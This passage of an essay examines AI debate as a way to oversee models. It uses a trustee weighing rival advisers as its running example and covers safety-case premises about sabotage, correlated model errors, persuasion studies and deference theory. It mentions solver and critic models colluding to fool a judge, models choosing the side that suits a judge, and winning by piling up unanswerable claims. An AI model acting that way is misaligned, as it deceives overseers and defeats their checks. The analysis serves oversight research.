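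Continued training cannot undo harm already done, so the fourth premise requires that a few bad actions do little damage. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If the bad actions were independent, the chance of sabotage in a given run would be about one in nine million. But a system that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average error rate. The developer therefore has to limit the errors in each run as well as the average, and prevent separate runs from working together. Resetting the data centre is meant to help with this. The developer would also use a research paper only if it passed several debates about its accuracy.

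Buhl and colleagues say that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques. It would also fail for a system that could cause a disaster with one or two actions, because neither the third nor the fourth premise would hold.

### What developers and institutes report

Google DeepMind's publications from August 2026 describe experiments but do not mention training a released model with debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect that current AI models will supply the rewards for training the next generation, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. They plan to try debate on tasks without clear answers and to reduce the critic's hacking.

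The UK AI Security Institute based the alignment part of its research agenda on the gaps in its sketch. Buhl and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. But Buhl and colleagues give no example of a company or government approving a system because of debate. Neither institution documents any deployment of the method.

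Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a developer could use debate on live systems by first training models to debate, then occasionally running the full debate on an answer to look for bad behaviour. They think it would be risky to wait to introduce debate until the models might already be untrustworthy, because the solver and the critic could then easily collude to fool the judge.

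## Choosing the rivals and the rules

In the DeepMind experiments, a word limit determined whether the critic helped the solver or ruined its training. Before anyone questions her adviser, the trustee must likewise pick the rival and decide what each specialist may see, how long they may speak and whether they may change their minds. For her purposes, rules are fair if the result depends on who is right and on as little else as possible. Treating both sides identically can be unfair in this sense. For example, a five-minute limit favours a speaker who makes a mistake in one minute that the other side would need ten to correct.

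### Persuasive skill

A win is weaker evidence when the winner would probably have won anyway, as the example of the star debater showed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how unequal persuaders can be. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose topics they expected to argue well, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then chatted by text with members of the public and tried to raise their agreement with a British policy proposal, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

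The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

Coaching hardly helped. After two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point, 43 returning debaters improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and were still 4.1 points behind the AI. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

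At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false barely correlated with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up (0.05).

A judge who looks for unrebutted points, as Goldman advises, can be misled by a debater who makes claims faster than a rival can answer them. If an honest specialist can answer 12 claims in the time his opponent takes to make 37, then 25 go unanswered, and the judge will count them in the opponent's favour even if they are all false. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations about political opinions with no opponent present, so they did not test how well a rival could limit this effect. Their results still suggest that equal limits on length and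 speed are an easy way to even out persuasive skill.

If both debaters are willing to argue either side, the judge can also have them swap sides and debate again. She learns something about the answer if the same answer wins both times, but if the same debater wins both times, she mostly learns who debates better. With AI models, she could instead use two copies of one model, which are equally persuasive but have the same blind spots.

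### Rivals who make the same mistakes

Suppose both specialists learned from the same textbook that interest rates never jump by three points in a month. If they both recommend the hedge because of this, there will be no debate. If they disagree about the hedge for some other reason, neither will question the assumption, so the trustee won't learn of the main flaw even from a lively debate.

AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to questions with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared slightly more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came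 from different companies and had different designs.

Shared errors can mislead someone who relies on agreement between models. Suppose two models each get 20% of multiple-choice questions wrong. If their errors are independent, about 2% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. But if they are both wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, about 9% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. A developer who held a debate only when the models disagreed would not examine these shared errors.

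Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even after allowing for how often accurate models would agree by chance. AI judges also favoured models that made mistakes like their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model had been right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama). An AI judge may therefore be biased towards the debater it resembles more, although these judges assessed single answers without hearing a critic.

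People seem to make more varied mistakes than language models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among human forecasters. If all the errors are about the same size, averaging three forecasts with an error correlation of 0.77 is only as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, it is as good as averaging 2.1 independent ones.

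Shared errors may harm a vote more than a debate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. So on nearly every question, a debate could have included a model with the right answer, even if the majority outvoted it. Some of these outvoted models were probably just lucky, though, and a judge would still have to recognise which model was right.

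Choosing a rival from a different company does not ensure that its errors are independent. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better predictor of shared errors. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models, used a compression program to estimate how many patterns each pair's writing had in common, and checked how often each pair made the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167 and those with the least similar averaged 0.086. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). The relationship between shared patterns and shared errors was fairly weak, and even the pairs with the least similar patterns shared more errors than chance would explain.

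The trustee could apply the same idea by choosing a specialist who uses different data or a different kind of model, not just one from another firm. But a specialist whose expertise is too distant may not understand the hedge well enough to criticise it.

### Sincere opponents and assigned ones

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that to feel the full force of the other side's arguments, a person has to hear them from people who believe them and will do their best to defend them. Hearing them from one's own teachers is not enough. If nobody disputes an important truth, Mill recommended imagining opponents and giving them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent.

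Some of the researchers behind the October 2026 study had earlier compared sincere debaters with insincere ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four AI models about 300 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models were more persuasive to an AI judge when they argued for the view they had stated. But when another AI model compared arguments side by side, it gave higher ratings to those that the debaters had written against their own views, particularly for clarity and relevance.

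Since these questions had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether sincere debaters lead judges to the truth more often. They probably do if their beliefs are usually right, because the correct side then gets the more persuasive advocate. But a sincerely mistaken expert would have the same advantage.

Letting debaters choose their own side does not guarantee sincerity either. When the researchers told a model about a judge whose values conflicted with the model's view, it tended to choose the side that suited the judge. A consultant who hopes for more work from the trustee might do the same.

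A sincere opponent is also better because his disagreement is itself evidence, unlike that of a specialist hired to attack the hedge. The trustee could ask several specialists what they thought of the hedge, without saying which answer she wanted, then choose her rival from those who objected. If nobody objected, she could hire a devil's advocate instead.

### Evidence, quotations and turns

The rival needs to see everything the adviser saw, including his data and the workings of his model. Suppose the rival would find a fatal flaw in a bad scheme 60% of the time with these files and 10% of the time with only a sales brochure, and would never find one in a good scheme. If the scheme survives the rival's attack, the likelihood ratio in its favour is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, when he has the files, and 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, when he has only the brochure. The debate is therefore almost worthless as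 a test if the adviser withholds the files, even if he has nothing to hide.

The trustee also needs to know that the specialists' quotations are genuine. In Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories, a program marked the quotations that matched the text, so the judge did not have to trust the debaters. But such a program cannot detect whether an accurate quotation is misleading. The adviser might quote a report that the hedge "performed well" and leave out "until 2008". A rival with the same report can supply the rest of the sentence.

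Whoever speaks last can make claims that nobody gets to answer. Carro and colleagues compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which the second speaker saw the first speaker's argument in each round. Seeing it gave the second speaker a significant advantage. Writing at the same time removes this advantage, and each side can still respond in the next round. Simultaneous arguments did badly in Glazer and Rubinstein's model because there was no next round. If the specialists speak in turn, the trustee could instead forbid new claims in the closing statements.

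Equal time is a reasonable default, but she could keep opening statements short and then give both sides extra time on any claim they still dispute. This would leave room for long corrections and make it harder to win by piling up claims.

### False balance

Even a capable and sincere rival can give a judge the wrong impression of how divided a profession is. Almost any claim has someone willing to dispute it, and a debate has one speaker on each side whether the profession is evenly split or nearly unanimous.

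*The Problem With Experts*, a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, describes an experiment by Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo. Participants saw how many experts agreed, disagreed or were uncertain about various economic questions. On one question the split was 93 to 2, with 5 uncertain, and on another it was 38 to 36, with 27 uncertain. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who did found it much harder to distinguish questions with a strong consensus from those without one, even though they had also seen the numbers. The comments also affected whether they thought there was enough agreement to guide public policy.

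Koehler suggested three explanations. Picturing one expert on each side may distort people's impression of the whole profession. People may find it hard to discount a plausible argument even when they know that few experts accept it. Or seeing experts contradict each other may make them feel that the whole subject is uncertain. The last explanation fits the mock jurors who took an opposing expert's presence as a sign that scientists were divided.

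Koehler's participants knew how many experts held each view, so telling a judge about the consensus isn't enough. She could write down her confidence before the debate and revise it only by the likelihood ratio of the result. The right side wins an even debate 70% of the time, so if she starts out 90% confident in a view because nearly all specialists hold it, and the dissenter wins such a debate, she should still be about 79% confident in that view. She should also keep count of the specialists she approached. If she asked 30 and only two objected to the hedge, the other 28 are evidence too, even though they won't be at the debate.

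Slaw points out that a consensus often covers only general principles. Experts in a lawsuit usually apply those principles to the facts of one case, and nobody has polled the profession about that case. Similarly, there may be a consensus about hedging in general but not about the trustee's scheme. The column also notes that lone dissenters have sometimes been right, so a strong consensus is a reason to set a high starting probability, not to cancel the debate.

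### Looking for the exact disagreement

Courts, scientists and AI researchers have tried formats in which experts work out together where they disagree. Australian courts developed a procedure called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", and courts in England and Wales formally adopted a version in 2013. Opposing experts usually meet before the hearing and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. They then give evidence side by side. The judge takes them through the disputed points one at a time, and the experts can comment on each other's answers or question each other directly.

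Concurrent evidence should help because it leaves less of the questioning to lawyers, who are often poor at spotting flaws in research. But evaluations have mostly asked judges, lawyers and experts what they thought of the procedure, which doesn't show whether it leads to more correct decisions. A senior or forceful expert might also get their way in the private meeting, and the judge would see only that the experts had agreed.

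In adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed, scientists who disagree work together to design a study or reanalyse data, often with a neutral colleague's help. Ideally, they agree beforehand on what each theory predicts. Kahneman used the method in a dispute about money and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising. The two sides then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off at around $100,000 for roughly the least happy fifth of people but kept rising for the rest.

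A judge who had to choose between Kahneman and Killingsworth could not have reached this answer, because each was right about a different group of people. But adversarial collaboration takes a long time and doesn't always settle the dispute. In a 2025 study with 256 participants, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed in advance on tests of their predictions. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, and neither side gave up its theory. The trustee could still use the idea on a small scale. Before anyone runs the adviser's model on interest rates from earlier decades, the adviser and his rival could write down how large a loss would show that the hedge was unsafe.

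Jiang and colleagues adapted this kind of cooperation for AI models in their disagreement-resolution protocol, published in July 2026. Two models that have given different answers read each other's arguments and look for the crux, meaning the premise or step that the disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

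With the new format, the judge was right 12.9 percentage points more often than after a standard debate. The largest gain was 27.5 points, when one judge's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 46.8% to 74.3%. The table also compares the new format with two other baselines, showing the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges.

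| Pair of experts | Stronger expert alone | Judge reads two separate cases | Standard debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Both pairs | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

The new format looks less impressive against these other baselines. With the first pair, the judge did better by reading a separate case from each expert, with no exchange between them. Over both pairs, a judge who always believed the stronger expert would have done better still, though she would have needed to know which one that was. To remove this advantage, the researchers repeated the test on questions where each expert was right about half the time. Their twelve results average about 59% for the new format and 42% for debate. The cooperative exchange therefore seems to have brought out some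 of the truth, but debate was easy to beat because it did worse than a coin toss.

In practice the judge had little effect on the final answer. The experts reached agreement in 607 of 619 exchanges, and the judge adopted their answer in 605 of those. Nearly all the mistakes must therefore have come from experts who agreed on a wrong answer.

An expert's concession is useful evidence only if the expert gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones. In the published figures, Kimi K2 gave up its answer in 48% of the rounds in which that answer was wrong and 27% of those in which it was right, so a change of answer was evidence that its first answer was wrong, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. GPT-4o gave up wrong answers 87% of the time and right ones 86%, so its concessions were almost worthless as evidence.

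Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are honestly looking for the truth, and say that a dishonest model would be a danger to either format. But the danger looks greater when experts are allowed to concede. A liar who never gave way would usually persuade a partner as compliant as GPT-4o, and the judge would then accept their agreement. In a standard debate, the honest expert would still be objecting at the end. Stronger judges also did about 3 points worse with the new format than with debate in a comparison using the first pair of experts, while the weakest judges did 6.3 points better.

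The trustee can allow concessions and still guard against empty ones. She could ask her adviser and his rival for a joint list of what they agree on and what they dispute, as a court would. Either could concede a point, but he would have to name the fact or calculation that changed his mind, so she could ask the other about it. They would then debate only the points still in dispute, and neither would have to pretend to disagree about the rest.

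## When to defer, and when waiting for a debate is worth it

Waiting can cost the trustee more than the debate is worth to her. She doesn't buy the hedge until her adviser and his rival finish arguing, so the fund stays exposed, and the hedge's price may go up meanwhile.

### What a debate is worth

Suppose she thinks her adviser is 80% likely to be right. In units of $10,000, buying the hedge gains the fund 10 if he is right and loses it 30 if he is wrong. Not buying leaves the fund where it is. If she buys at once, the average result is

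0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

Now suppose she can first hold a debate that the right side wins 70% of the time, and that she buys only if her adviser wins. He will be right and win in 56% of cases, and be wrong and win in 6%, so the average result is

0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 30 = 3.8.

The debate is therefore worth 1.8, or $18,000. If the rival's fee and the delay together cost more than that, she should buy now.

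The debate has this value only because the result can change what she does. Since a mistake costs three times what a success gains, she needs to be at least 75% confident before buying. A win raises her confidence to 90% and a loss lowers it to 63%, so she buys only after a win. If a mistake cost only 10, she would need to be 50% confident. She would then buy no matter who won, so the debate would be worth nothing, even if it taught her a lot about interest rates.

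| Loss if he is wrong | Buy at once | Buy only if he wins | Value of the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 60 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | −12 | −0.4 | 0 |

The debate is worth most when she would otherwise be torn between buying and not buying, which happens here at a loss of 40. It is worth nothing at a loss of 100, because even a win would not justify buying, so high stakes alone are not a reason to wait.

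The value also depends on how good she is at judging. With the original loss of 30, even a debate that the right side always won would be worth only 6. If the right side won 88% of the time, the debate would be worth 4.3. People who read AI debates in a study by Carro and colleagues judged correctly 58.6% of the time, and at that accuracy the debate would be worth about 0.2. Below about 57%, it would be worth nothing.

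She may also be able to buy the hedge first and hold the debate afterwards. Suppose she can cancel for a fee of 1, and the hedge can do no harm before the debate ends. She would cancel in the 38% of cases where her adviser loses, so buying now would be worth 3.8 − 0.38, or about 3.4. That is better than waiting if the delay costs more than 0.38. She faces a strict choice between trusting her adviser and waiting only when she can't undo the decision.

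### How much weight a superior's word should carry

The 80% in this calculation is an assumption. Philosophers disagree about how a layperson should estimate such a figure when she already has some evidence of her own.

The most deferential answer is the preemption view. Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. On this view, someone is an authority for a person if that person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

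The main argument for always deferring to a more reliable adviser comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the adviser is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and the trustee about 60%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree 44% of the time, and the adviser will be right in 73% of those disagreements. If the trustee always follows him, she will be right 80% of the time. If she sticks to her own opinion in half of their disagreements, she will be right 70% of the time. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes experiments that Zagzebski uses to make the same point. When a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats learn to bet on green every time. People bet on green about 75% of the time, which makes them right in only about 62% of cases.

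Another philosopher, Arnon Keren, objected that a layperson who disagrees with the authority has a third option, to suspend judgement. Zagzebski replied that the authority has this option too. If he thought the evidence was inconclusive, he could have said so, and the layperson's record will still be best if she suspends judgement only when he does.

On the preemption view, a lost debate matters mainly because it may show that the adviser is no longer an authority on the question. Zagzebski accepts that a person can conclude that an authority is no more reliable than she is on a particular matter, and that concluding this very often will weaken her belief in his general superiority. But one defeat leaves the adviser 63% likely to be right. If the trustee would be right only 60% of the time by herself, he is still more reliable than she is, and she should apparently go on believing him. This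 doesn't help her much, because she needs to be 75% confident before she buys. Zagzebski grants that degrees of authority matter when authorities compete, though she thinks that dividing one's trust by percentages misses something about commitment to, say, a church.

Lackey objects that preemption leaves people unable to reject an outrageous claim. If a woman takes her pastor as an authority on morals and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, his word replaces all her evidence to the contrary. Lackey also points out that a cult member can conscientiously judge that the cult's teachings will survive her reflection better than her own ideas, because the cult shaped the beliefs she reflects with. In Lackey's view, which philosophers call the total-evidence view, an expert is an adviser whose testimony the listener should weigh with everything else she knows.

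*Preemptive Authority* defends preemption against cases like the pastor's by arguing that laypeople can reject some outrageous expert judgements without giving up the preemption view. But it also argues that they shouldn't reject a judgement just because it is outrageous, since some outrageous judgements are true. In a debate, a rival could lead laypeople to reject a sound claim by making it seem absurd.

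On the total-evidence view, the trustee can weigh the defeat, the unanswered question about earlier decades and her adviser's past successes together, but she risks counting something twice. If he had already allowed for the short run of data when he said he was 95% sure, she shouldn't mark his opinion down again for the same reason.

A compromise that aims only at accuracy is for the trustee to average her degree of confidence with her adviser's, giving his a weight equal to her confidence that he is the better judge of the question. If she is 90% sure that he is, he is 95% sure that the hedge is safe, and she would be 50% sure on her own, she should end up 90.5% sure (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50). Her own opinion still counts a little unless she is certain that he is the better judge, in which case the compromise becomes preemption.

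When two experts disagree, she can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks that expert is to be the better judge. Suppose the adviser puts the hedge's chance of being safe at 95% and the rival puts it at 20%. If the two seem equally good judges, her estimate should be 57.5%. If the adviser's defeat makes her think the rival is twice as likely as the adviser to be the better judge, it should be 45%. To decide how far one defeat should shift the weights, she also needs to know how often the better judge wins, which the formula doesn't provide. The formula applies only if she has no relevant evidence that the experts lack.

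### Setting trust before the argument starts

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Elga deals with that last case by distinguishing two kinds of complete deference. He treats his weather forecaster as an "expert" if he simply adopts her probability of rain. But if he has secretly been seeding the clouds, he should treat her as a "guru" and adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. A rival who shows that rates jumped sharply in the 1970s may have told the adviser something he didn't know. If so, the trustee should find out what the adviser thinks now. Even if the adviser lost the debate, he may still be the best person to say what the new fact means for the hedge.

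Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. If his weather forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people can be wrong about who is a good adviser.

For ordinary cases, he proposes that when you find an adviser disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand, when considering a disagreement in those circumstances. Suppose you know that a friend can't think straight in the heat, and you would have been 80% confident of being right if the two of you disagreed on a hot day. If you then do disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that you are right. The circumstances may include how tired each of you was or how absurd each found the other's answer, but not the details of the disputed reasoning, because the judgement would then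 depend on the reasoning in dispute.

The trustee can apply this to a superior who loses a debate. Beforehand, she estimates how likely he is to be right if he loses an even debate by failing to answer a direct question. If her estimate is 63% and he loses that way, she should still think he has a 63% chance of being right. The debate may leave her with a vivid impression that he is a fool, but that impression comes from arguments she can't properly assess.

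The original 80% is sensible if the trustee hired someone to attack the hedge whatever he thought of it. But suppose she finds a specialist who is as reliable as her adviser, formed his opinion independently and sincerely thinks the hedge is unsafe. By the rule, his disagreement alone should lower her confidence in the hedge from 80% to 50%. An even debate could then raise it only to 70%, which isn't enough for her to buy, so there would be no point in holding one. She would need a kind of debate that the right side wins more than 75% of the time.

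Elga also gives a reason to be wary of Zagzebski's remark about repeatedly judging an authority wrong. In his example, two friends watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them favoured his own verdict each time, he would gradually become convinced he was the better judge without ever checking a result. A trustee who keeps deciding that her adviser is wrong about bonds could come to trust her own judgement over his in the same way. Debates do not prevent this if she picks the winners by her own impression and never finds out who was right.

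### Deferring to an AI system

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers whether the outputs of a very reliable AI system should replace a user's own reasons. This question is narrower than Bostrom's about superintelligence, since it can already arise with a program that reads scans better than radiologists. Raz's argument seems especially strong here, because such a system may be very accurate and never gets tired.

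Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption get stronger too. No authority considers everything, but users who know a system's success rate may assume it has already considered whatever they noticed. Systems that also shape what people read can entrench a mistake without anyone noticing. A doctor who drops her own diagnosis in favour of an unexplained output loses her reasons and gets none in return. This last objection applies less to chatbots, which give reasons when asked, although those may not be the reasons that produced the answer.

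He proposes that a user should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless one of these conditions holds:

- the question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- the user has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not consider

Lange calls this a total-evidence view, but it looks to me more like deference with exceptions, because a user who finds none of the four conditions defers. Lange admits that few current systems would qualify for deference, and mentions narrow medical imaging programs as among the closest.

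The condition about disagreement is where a debate would begin. But Lange's user can defer until someone objects, while under the debate test she must look for an objector first. The difference matters because AI models often share mistakes, so a second model may not object to a wrong answer. However, looking for an objector every time would be absurd for a system that answers thousands of routine questions a day. The calculation about the hedge suggests a compromise in which she looks for one when a successful objection would change what she did and the harm from a mistake would far outweigh the effort of the search.

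### The case for not weighing arguments at all

Michael Huemer argues in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* that laypeople usually do worse by assessing the arguments on a public controversy than by following the experts. If one instrument is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and you can use only one, you should use the first, even if the second is your own mind. When experts agree, thinking for yourself leads you either to their conclusion or away from one that is probably true. When they disagree, even people with great advantages over you have failed to settle the question, so Huemer thinks you should suspend judgement.

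Huemer supports this with a puzzle about students. An undergraduate who has taken a course in critical thinking studies a question carefully, reaches a firm conclusion and reports it to a philosophy professor who has no time to study the question. The professor wouldn't adopt the conclusion on that basis. But if the student's methods aren't reliable enough for the professor to trust, Huemer asks, why does the professor tell the student to trust them?

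This is a good argument for following a broad consensus, and the trustee should do so if she finds one about her hedge. But Huemer concedes that people may have to think for themselves about matters that nobody discusses in public, such as decisions in their own lives, or when experts are so biased that they haven't made a serious effort to reason well. The first exception largely applies to the trustee, since no community of experts has studied this scheme, and the second may apply too. Suspending judgement doesn't get her out of the decision, because not buying the hedge is also a choice.

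His two instruments also suggest a reply if she can use both. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time and her verdict on a debate is right 60% of the time. When they conflict, the adviser is still more likely to be right, at 73%, so her verdict should never make her believe the opposite of what he says. But a conflicting verdict should stop her from buying, because she needs 75%. Using both instruments is worth 0.4 more than using the better one alone. A judge can therefore be much less reliable than the expert and still gain from listening to the expert's critics.

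Huemer doubts that mixing the two methods is worth the risk, because a layperson's own impression deserves little weight beside those of many experts, and people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. His worry is reasonable, since the trustee has only 0.4 to gain and could easily lose more by overrating her own verdict. She therefore needs to set the weight in advance.

### When every rebuttal is convincing

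When Scott Alexander read the dispute over Velikovsky, each new rebuttal convinced him. His experience raises the opposite worry, that the trustee should ignore the debate even after it has taken place. His original post, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), is named for the state he ended up in, where he doesn't try to evaluate the arguments because he knows that any attempt is a bad idea.

The post began with a friend who complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of believing a conclusion once someone had proved it to them. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that this would be a terrible skill for most people to have. He thought he could out-argue the average high-school dropout on almost any subject, whichever side he took. If she accepted every argument she couldn't answer, any swindler could convince her of anything, so her refusal to believe anything that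 sounds weird protects her. He saw something similar in responsible doctors, who ignore exciting new studies until many more have confirmed them, because so many studies turn out to be wrong.

He still trusted his own reason in most cases and did not recommend helplessness about everything. He made an exception for carefully constructed arguments, known to be deceptive, in fields he knew little about. He also granted that only people who never learn to be helpless can discover that something everyone believes is false.

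Some readers of the post had more success. One reported that, after enough replies and counter-replies about evolution and creationism, it becomes clear who is right. Alexander answered that this dispute is unusual because biologists have rebutted creationists point by point, which historians rarely do with pseudohistorians. His answer suggests that he had often been reading disputes in which one side had prepared and the other hadn't taken part. An organised debate can correct that by bringing in an able opponent and making each side answer the same question, but it can't help a judge who finds both answers perfectly convincing.

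Another reader checked whatever she could. When she couldn't judge a whole book on fitness, she looked for mistakes in its arithmetic. Someone replied that he knew people with science doctorates who believed in hoaxes and were just as sure of themselves.

A judge can test whether she is better than chance at picking the right side in disputes on a subject. The trustee could read 20 old disputes about investments whose outcomes she doesn't know, pick a side in each, and then look up who was right. If she were guessing, she would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If she gets around ten right, she should follow Alexander's advice and keep the opinion she had before the debate. The test takes some evenings, but she would lose much more from a bad hedge.

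### No equal rival

Sometimes no equally able rival is available. The adviser may have invented the method, or the expert may be an AI system far ahead of any other. If the trustee insists on waiting for an equal rival, she will wait indefinitely and learn nothing while the harm from delay grows. The lack of a rival isn't evidence against the adviser, so she has to rely on her 80% and whatever else she can find out.

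A debate with a weaker rival still helps a little. Suppose the adviser would win 95% of the time when he is right and 90% of the time when he is wrong. A win would raise the trustee's confidence in him only from 80% to 81%, while a loss would lower it to 67%. With the original stakes, this debate is worth about 0.2. She could improve the debate by giving the rival more time, or by dividing the scheme among several critics. A statistician could examine how the adviser fitted his model, and a bond trader could examine the prices he assumed, even if neither could have designed the hedge.

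*Epistemic deference*, a short online note about choosing whom to trust, suggests methods that need no rival. She could check random parts of the argument thoroughly, look at how his bets and predictions turned out, or question him on a subject she knows well. The last is the easiest to arrange, but his skill in her field may be weak evidence of his skill in his own.

### A draw, or two wrong answers

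A draw can still be evidence. Suppose that 25% of the adviser's debates end in a draw when he is right and 40% when he is wrong, because he can usually defend a true claim convincingly. A draw should then lower the trustee's confidence from 80% to 71%, and she shouldn't buy. If draws are equally common either way, she should stay at 80% and buy. Huemer's advice to suspend judgement when experts disagree doesn't settle whether she should buy, because she arranged this disagreement herself.

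Both experts may also be wrong. Suppose the adviser recommends one hedge and the rival another, and the trustee thinks there is a 40% chance that the adviser's is best, a 30% chance that the rival's is, and a 30% chance that the fund would be better off with neither. The adviser wins the debate 70% of the time if his hedge is best, 30% if the rival's is, and 50% if neither is. If he wins, the chance that his hedge is best rises from 40% to 54%, but the chance that neither is best falls only from 30% to 29%. To learn whether the fund needs a hedge at all, the trustee has to make that the subject of the debate and find someone to argue that it doesn't.

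### Questions that a test can settle

If she can test the claim directly, she should compare the costs of the test and the debate. Running the adviser's model on interest rates from earlier decades might show with 95% accuracy whether the hedge is safe. Buying only if the hedge passed would be worth 7.3 on average, so the test would be worth 5.3, almost three times as much as the debate. If she could run the test, she would gain very little from also holding the debate.

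One of Alexander's readers similarly advised never trusting an argument that nobody has tested against reality. Alexander replied that evidence usually leaves people room to choose which studies to believe and how to interpret them. The adviser might say that the 1970s don't count because central banks behaved differently then. A short debate about which decades are relevant, held before the test, could therefore be worth more than a long one about the hedge itself.

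A good enough track record can make even that unnecessary. Zagzebski observes that a satellite navigation system can be an authority for a driver. Most drivers couldn't follow an argument about how it works, but they don't need one because they find out several times a day whether it took them to the right place.
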